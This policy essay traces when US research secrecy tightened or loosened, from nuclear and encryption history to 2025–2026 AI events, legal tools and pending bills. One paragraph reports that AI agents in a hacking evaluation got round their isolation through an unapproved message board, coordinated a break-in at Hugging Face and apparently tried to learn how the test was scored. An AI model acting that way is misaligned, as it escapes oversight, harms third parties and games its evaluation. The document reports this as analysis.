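The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, but the Energy Department did not begin its major disclosures of long-held nuclear secrets until December 7, 1993, under President Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary. Over the next few years, the department released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stocks of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and most of the classified research on laser fusion. Steven Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, calls this the biggest break in the history of nuclear secrecy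 since the government first described the bomb project in 1945, and a newspaper columnist compared it to Pearl Harbor.

The delay suggests that the end of the Cold War made openness possible but was not enough to bring it about. Aftergood concludes that choosing a leader committed to openness does more than rewriting a rule. O'Leary's successors behaved more like her predecessors. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book on the subject, says officials soon reasserted secrecy in the name of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

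Political scientists call an arrangement that resists change in this way a "policy monopoly". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in such a monopoly, stable conditions control both how people define an issue and who gets to take part. Nuclear secrecy is a good example, because outsiders need clearances to join the discussion. O'Leary interrupted the monopoly but didn't end it. Still, nobody could take back the facts she had released, so openness can also be hard to reverse.

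Classification rules set by executive order have also depended on who was president. In 1978 President Carter told officials to leave information unclassified if they had reasonable doubt about whether to classify it. Reagan reversed this in 1982, requiring officials to protect such information until someone decided whether it should be classified. Clinton restored a version of Carter's rule in 1995, George W. Bush removed it in 2003, and Obama brought it back in 2009. The changes follow the president's party more closely than any series of shocks, although Bush's came 18 months after September 11.

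### Encryption and the Chinese espionage allegations

In the early 1990s, the State Department licensed the export of encryption as if it were a weapon. Companies could generally sell mass-market programs abroad only with keys of up to 40 bits, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days. The Clinton administration moved most encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996 and allowed 56-bit keys if companies promised to develop ways for the government to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The White House announced in September 1999 that it would drop most of the limits, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

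Steady commercial pressure explains the collapse of the encryption controls more convincingly than any single event. The code-breaking machine did embarrass the government, and a panel of judges ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999. But software companies had complained for years about losing sales, and a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products in June 1999, which made it hard to argue that American controls were keeping strong encryption from anyone.

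The change is more striking because it came during a spy scare. In March 1999 The New York Times reported that China had stolen design information about an American nuclear warhead, and in May a House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. Congress responded by creating a separate agency, which still exists, to run the weapons laboratories. Congress also required lie-detector tests for some staff and limited visits by researchers from certain countries.

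The evidence against the main suspect was much weaker than the headlines suggested. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with mishandling files but never with giving secrets to China. The government held him in solitary confinement for about nine months before he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologized to him. The laboratory reforms stayed in place, so an allegation can evidently lead to tighter secrecy even if the government never proves it in court.

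Two other restrictions from this period came too early for the spying allegations to have caused them. Both were in a defense law of October 1998, which put commercial satellites back under the State Department's stricter export controls and ordered a check for nuclear secrets in old files awaiting declassification. An earlier dispute over American companies' dealings with the Chinese rocket industry better explains the satellite rule. Most commercial satellites stayed under those controls until 2014, and manufacturers complained for years before then that foreign competitors were taking their customers.

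### September 11 and the anthrax letters

Before 2001, American laboratories had to register if they shipped or received certain dangerous germs, but not if they only kept them. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and letters containing anthrax killed five more that autumn. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October, barred several groups from possessing the listed germs, including most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. A law passed in June 2002 required laboratories to register the germs they held and required government background checks for the people who handled them.

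In December 2001 President Bush gave the health secretary the power to classify information. By early 2002 the government was withdrawing more than 6,600 technical documents from public access, mostly about chemical and biological weapons.

Higgs describes the PATRIOT Act as mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted. That supports his view of how officials use a crisis, but it also means the attacks explain the timing of those provisions better than their content. The germ rules, which are still in force, are more clearly linked to the anthrax letters because they dealt directly with who could possess such germs.

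It is unclear whether the government learned the right lesson from the anthrax letters. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, had sent them. He died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, a ban on foreign researchers would not have stopped the attack.

Even after September 11, the government didn't restrict everything. In November 2001, Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed in writing that Reagan's 1985 policy on fundamental research still applied. Two days after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for giving the government a way to read encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. By then, banks and software companies depended on strong encryption, and foreign encryption products were easy to get.

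### The events compared

The table also includes three discoveries covered earlier. It is a small sample of famous American cases, and it can't show how often similar events had no effect.

Research secrecy tightened somewhat after each of the four espionage episodes, but it did not clearly tighten after either Soviet advance. A likely reason is that a spy case suggests someone let a secret out, so stricter rules look like the remedy. When a rival succeeds, officials may conclude that secrecy has already failed or is holding back their own side. The distinction between spy cases and Soviet advances is partly a matter of timing, because Americans learned how much spying had helped the Soviet bomb project only after the 1949 test.

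| Type of event | Episode | Direction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Canadian spy ring, 1946 | Tighter | Still in force |
| Espionage | Fuchs, 1950 | Tighter toward Britain | Until 1958 |
| Espionage | Soviet acquisition of technology, around 1980 | Tighter, then looser | Restrictions lasted a few years; the 1985 policy appears to remain |
| Espionage | Chinese espionage allegations, 1999 | Tighter at weapons laboratories | Partly still in force |
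| Adversary advance | Soviet bomb, 1949 | No clear change | – |
| Adversary advance | Sputnik, 1957 | Looser toward allies | Still in force |
| Attack | September 11 and anthrax, 2001 | Tighter for dangerous germs; no change for fundamental research or encryption | Germ rules still in force |
| Discovery | Nuclear fission, 1939–42 | Tighter | Until wartime classification replaced voluntary restraint |
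| Discovery | Public-key cryptography, 1977–81 | Little change | Voluntary review faded in the 1980s |
| Discovery | Bird flu experiments, 2011–12 | Papers published; funding rules tighter | Delay of some months; funding reviews lasted longer |
| Commercial pressure | Encryption exports, 1996–2000 | Looser | Still largely in force |
| None of these | End of the Cold War | Looser | Released facts stayed public; the policy faded |

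## When an emergency or a rival's advance would bring new restrictions

Spy scandals have usually tightened American research secrecy, while a rival's success has sometimes loosened it. But those cases come mostly from a time when the government owned the important secrets. In AI, companies own them, and many last only months. Five conditions probably make a new restriction on AI research more likely. They are inferences from the earlier cases and from how the legal instruments work, and they still need testing:

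1. Disclosing the result would itself arm an attacker.
2. Only a few organizations have the result.
3. The government believes its country is ahead.
4. Officials have a legal tool they can use without waiting for Congress.
5. A security agency already regards the field as its own.

Officials have a reason to restrict AI research when a result is dangerous, and restricting it is practical when few people or organizations hold it. If their country is ahead, officials also have a lead to protect. An emergency or a rival's advance should affect how quickly they act and whether they order restrictions or request them.

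### Five AI events and what followed

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and published a paper explaining how it had trained R1. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call". Several American agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop Americans from doing AI research with Chinese organizations, but it did not pass.

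Otherwise, the reaction favored openness. Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In July the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, and in August OpenAI released two. DeepSeek was only one reason for these decisions, but Washington had little to keep secret in its case, because the weights and method were already public and belonged to a foreign company.

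Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview before any known government request. On April 7, 2026, it gave the model to 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that such abilities would soon spread. For many unfixed flaws, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but anyone who later sees the description can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the description in April.

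The government then tried to keep the group small. In late April the White House opposed adding about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials cited security, but they also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without limiting the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that the NSA already had access. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). It later expanded the program to more organizations in the United States and abroad.

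The concern about computing power was that the government might not have the model for itself, not that attackers might use it. Earlier that month, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) had reported that officials were discussing using Mythos inside the government while still trying to blacklist its maker. The restrictions also did not fully work. Anthropic investigated unauthorized access after Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had got into the model.

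In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluation group METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. California later sued the company, but no restriction on research is known to have followed.

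The table applies the five conditions to these events and to two covered earlier, the June export order and the cryptography findings. The June order was itself a restriction, so the table uses the event that led to it, Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

| Event | Disclosure would arm attackers? | Few holders? | US believed it was ahead? | Legal tool ready? | A security agency's field? | What followed |
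|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Not directly | No | Yes, less confidently | No | No | No secrecy; more open models |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | Partly | Company limits; White House opposition to wider access |
| Report on Fable 5, June 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Export order lasting 18 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Slightly | No | Yes | Yes, but unused | Partly | Investigation and a lawsuit |
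| Cryptography findings, autumn 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Methods withheld; reported research pauses |

Two conditions fit the outcomes best: disclosure would be dangerous, and few parties hold the information. Both held for Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses, and neither clearly held for DeepSeek or Hugging Face. The Fable 5 case is less clear because the government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the reported bypass was. The Commerce Department acted on what officials believed, so a mistaken alarm could bring a restriction as easily as a correct one.

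The break-in at Hugging Face was alarming, but it looked like one company's failure to control its agents, not a leak of dangerous knowledge. The obvious remedies were inspection and liability. Other companies also needed to know what had gone wrong so they could protect their own systems.

The available law seems to affect what form a restriction takes more than whether the government seeks one. Commerce could have tried sending OpenAI a letter after the break-in, as it had with Anthropic a month earlier. For the cryptographic weaknesses, the government had no obvious legal power but reportedly relied on a request instead.

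These events don't show whether believing in a lead matters, because the US government believed it had one throughout. As late as September 2026, Trump insisted that the United States was "leading China, and all others" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Some older cases don't fit this pattern. American and British physicists withheld their fission papers in 1940 even though many feared Germany was ahead, so secrecy doesn't require a lead. In 1977 the NSA regarded cryptography as its own field and could have used export law, but too many people already had the academic work for the government to suppress it. In the clearest counterexample, two groups had bird flu results that might have helped an attacker, and both eventually published. No security agency controlled flu research, and health officials abroad needed the information.

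The list may also leave out two causes. One is the government's wish to use a capability itself, which was a factor with Mythos and could be one with code-breaking. The other is a complaint from a competitor. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reports that Trump said someone at a rival company had "turned Anthropic in" before the June order. If that is right, companies have an unhealthy incentive to search each other's products for flaws that might alarm officials.

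The evidence may also be incomplete. If VandeHei is right that the administration quietly held back models, an event that seems to have led to no secrecy may have led to a restriction that nobody has disclosed.

Biology may provide the next test. Hersman cites a 2025 study in which an AI model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of knowledge, though not of the ability to make a weapon. She expects models to reach dangerous thresholds in biology soon, and warns that government and industry have no established way to share information about such threats. A model that could design a dangerous germ would meet the conditions on danger and, at first, on the number of holders. But no single security agency dominates biology as the NSA dominates code-breaking. The five conditions therefore imply that the company would restrict the model first, and the government would respond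 more slowly than it did in cryptography. If a security agency took charge within days, the fifth condition would matter less than it seems to.

### A rival behind, level or ahead

A rival's advance changes what secrecy could accomplish, and the effect depends on where the rival ends up.

If the rival is close behind, the leader has something worth stealing and could lose its advantage through one leak. This is roughly how Washington sees China. In Congress, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The act's opening section describes privately owned American models as essential to economic and national security. As its title suggests, the act targets theft rather than publication by Americans.

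But a short lead also limits how long a secret is useful. If a rival will probably have an equivalent model in three months, classifying research for ten years makes little sense. A government in this position has more reason to guard weights, screen customers and delay selected findings than to classify whole areas of research. It also has a commercial reason for openness, since foreign companies may adopt the rival's free models if American ones are closed. DeepSeek's release suggests that this commercial pressure can outweigh the fear of leaks.

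When two rivals are level, a single discovery could put either of them ahead. Officials would want to hide any new method, even though an equally capable rival is the one most likely to find it independently, and they would want to know what the rival was hiding. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about which is stronger. Each might then enter a crisis expecting to win. Level rivals therefore have an unusually good reason to let inspectors see at least how capable their systems are, while keeping the methods secret.

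The main argument that a rival's lead favors openness is a good one for general research methods. The rival already has the result, so hiding it would mostly slow the country trying to catch up, because that country's own researchers could no longer learn from each other. Openness would also let allies share the work, as Eisenhower argued after Sputnik. The country that is behind can also read what the leader publishes, and it has fewer discoveries of its own to lose.

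The argument that a country has less reason for secrecy when it is behind is weaker for weapons and software flaws. A country that is behind in AI still has reason to keep a working attack on a common cipher from criminals. Sputnik led the United States to share nuclear secrets with Britain, but not with the public. A country that is behind may also hide its effort to catch up so that the leader doesn't sabotage it. The Soviet Union kept its first bomb project extremely secret while it was behind the United States.

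The leader has a similar fear. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals might attack the data centers before the project was finished. They think the leading country could avoid a serious risk of war if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or believed they could still win. But the project is probably too large to hide. A leader might therefore be safer if its rivals could see that the race was close, though it would then be less certain to win.

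Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, American secrecy justified by such a race could help start one, because China would have to guess what the United States was hiding.

### Emergency powers

An emergency can make officials more willing to restrict research, but it doesn't automatically give them the power to do so. The two laws that come up most often are poorly suited to AI research.

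The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Presidents used the act to keep the export regulations, including controls on technical knowledge, in force from 2001 to 2018, after an older export law expired. The act doesn't let a president stop two Americans from discussing a theorem when no foreigner is involved.

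Congress also wrote exemptions into the act. One protects personal communications that don't transfer "anything of value" (GovInfo). The Berman Amendment, added in 1988, protects the import and export of information "regardless of format or medium of transmission", with examples that include publications, films and compact disks (CustomsMobile). A research paper easily fits this exemption, and an open-weight model arguably does too, though the government could object, as in a free-speech case, that people run weights instead of reading them.

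The information exemption doesn't protect exports that the government already controls under certain provisions of the older export law. Congress has since repealed most of that law, so lawyers could argue about whether today's export controls count. If those controls do count, the Commerce Department could put export controls on a training method and then claim that the exemption no longer applied.

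According to the encyclopedia article *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Treasury rules have also generally limited the exemption to material that is complete when the transaction takes place. A finished paper qualifies, but a model's answer doesn't exist until the customer asks a question, so the Treasury could argue that the exemption doesn't cover paid access to a model. That argument might fail in court. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's emergency restrictions on TikTok, largely because users share informational material through the app.

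The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly helps the government obtain supplies and information. The government can use it to make a company fill defense orders before other orders, or to demand information about an industry. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the second power to make developers report on the training and testing of their largest models. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In February 2026 Axios reported that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's restrictions. Both uses would have given the government more access to AI, but neither would have stopped a company from publishing.

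The government could use the Defense Production Act to impose secrecy indirectly. If it used a priority order to make a laboratory search for weaknesses in a cipher, the laboratory would be producing the results for the government, and officials could classify them under the ordinary rules. The laboratory's earlier findings would remain its own. No administration is known to have tried this with AI research, and a company could challenge the order as a misuse of a supply law.

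The First Amendment continues to apply in an emergency, though judges may be more willing to believe the government's warnings.

### Games, scenarios and forecasts

Simulation games suggest that governments would react late and that theft would be common. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024, in which players act as governments and AI companies competing to build radically more powerful AI. In these games, government policy was usually slow and reactive, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events.

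Companies in the games tended to side with their own governments. When governments took more control, nationalization was easier in China, while partnerships between government and companies were easier in the United States. Even when players agreed to slow down, deception was common and they found it hard to trust each other.

These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games. The rules put players in a race from the start, so the findings show how people act in a race but not how likely one is. The American events of 2026 resemble the partnerships in the games, but the government acted because it feared theft or misuse, before any major theft had become public.

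The best-known forecast of government control is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build superintelligence, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to startups. He expected the main researchers to move to a secure site, and he favored far stricter protection of model weights and algorithmic secrets. He thought private companies would still take part, much as contractors build weapons for the military.

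The idea gained some official support in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, as Katzke and Futerman report. The administration has not nationalized the leading laboratories, and they still sell their models to the public. But the NSA's review of unreleased models and its reported request for a pause are steps toward the supervision Aschenbrenner expected, and his deadline has not yet passed.

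*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how secrecy might tighten. China steals the weights of an advanced model from the leading American company in early 2027. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Later the government requires security clearances for people working on the models, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people worried about AI safety. A Chinese spy remains at the company despite these measures. American allies know little about the company's best systems because it uses them internally before releasing them.

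The scenario's clearance rule closely resembles the one the NSA is reportedly considering, but the real proposal came sooner and without a known theft of weights. The real proposal also covers only one sensitive field, not all frontier research. The scenario usefully illustrates how a company could lose staff without stopping a leak, but its sequence of events has not been a reliable guide so far.

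Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its AI timelines in November 2026. The forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. No well-known forecast gives a probability for new secrecy laws. Faster progress could make such laws more likely, because officials would have more to fear, or less likely, because any particular secret would become outdated sooner.

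### The Super Intelligence Force and pending bills

On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The week before, Trump had announced a voluntary accord with the leading AI companies.

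Clayton's appointment makes the fifth condition more likely to hold across AI as a whole, because he oversees the intelligence agencies. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president had already told the NSA, the director of national intelligence and other officials in a June 5 memorandum to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI. This work gives the agencies regular contact with the companies' AI researchers, though it doesn't itself restrict their research.

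The task force has no publicly known mandate to make research secret, and Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that it is focusing on how to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. If it keeps that focus, any new restriction is more likely to come through a request, a contract or an export letter than through a new statute.

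Congress could supply a stronger legal tool. As of December 4, none of the three main proposals was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government that power to block individual models, but would not set binding federal safety standards.
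- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

These bills target models rather than research papers, but they could still affect secrecy. Evaluators inside a company would create government records that officials could classify, and a license might give the government control over information the company produced. But a published law with deadlines and appeals could also replace some of the secret decisions of 2026. The details of those provisions matter more for research than whether a bill is labeled a safety law.

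A narrower proposal, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain AI security risks or coordinate delays to reduce them. This would make voluntary secrecy easier, because competitors could agree to hold something back without fear of an antitrust case. Neither this amendment nor Huizenga's is known to have become law.

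### Signs that restrictions are near

Public warnings have been poor early signs of new restrictions. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on June 12. Ten days later, intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking and that the timeline was "not years, it is months", according to NTD. The NSA issued its warning about cryptography on December 2, after the reported pauses had begun in October and November. A government may delay a warning until it has secured the information it wants to protect.

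Changes inside companies are likely to appear sooner. The clearest sign would be an instruction to stop using AI on a particular subject, followed by a rule that only a small, named team may continue. Job advertisements may begin to require American citizenship or a security clearance for work that is mostly mathematics. Foreign researchers may leave a project while their American colleagues stay.

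Outsiders can also watch for missing publications. A laboratory that regularly publishes on one subject may suddenly stop while its other papers continue. One company might do this to protect a product. If several competitors stop publishing on the same subject within weeks of each other, it is more likely that the government asked them all to stop, especially if the subject has little commercial value.

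Changes in how a company releases its models are another sign. The company may replace a planned public launch with a small preview and tell the government who is taking part, as OpenAI did in June. It may also stop offering a capability to foreign customers without explaining why. These changes are stronger evidence if officials have recently tested the model or want to use it themselves.

Formal steps are easier to verify but may come late. Commerce could publish a rule that defines controlled models by what they can do, the NSA could turn its reported clearance proposal into a contract requirement, or Congress could add research findings to a bill that now covers only models. An is-informed letter would involve no public notice, so the first visible sign might be that a model stops working.
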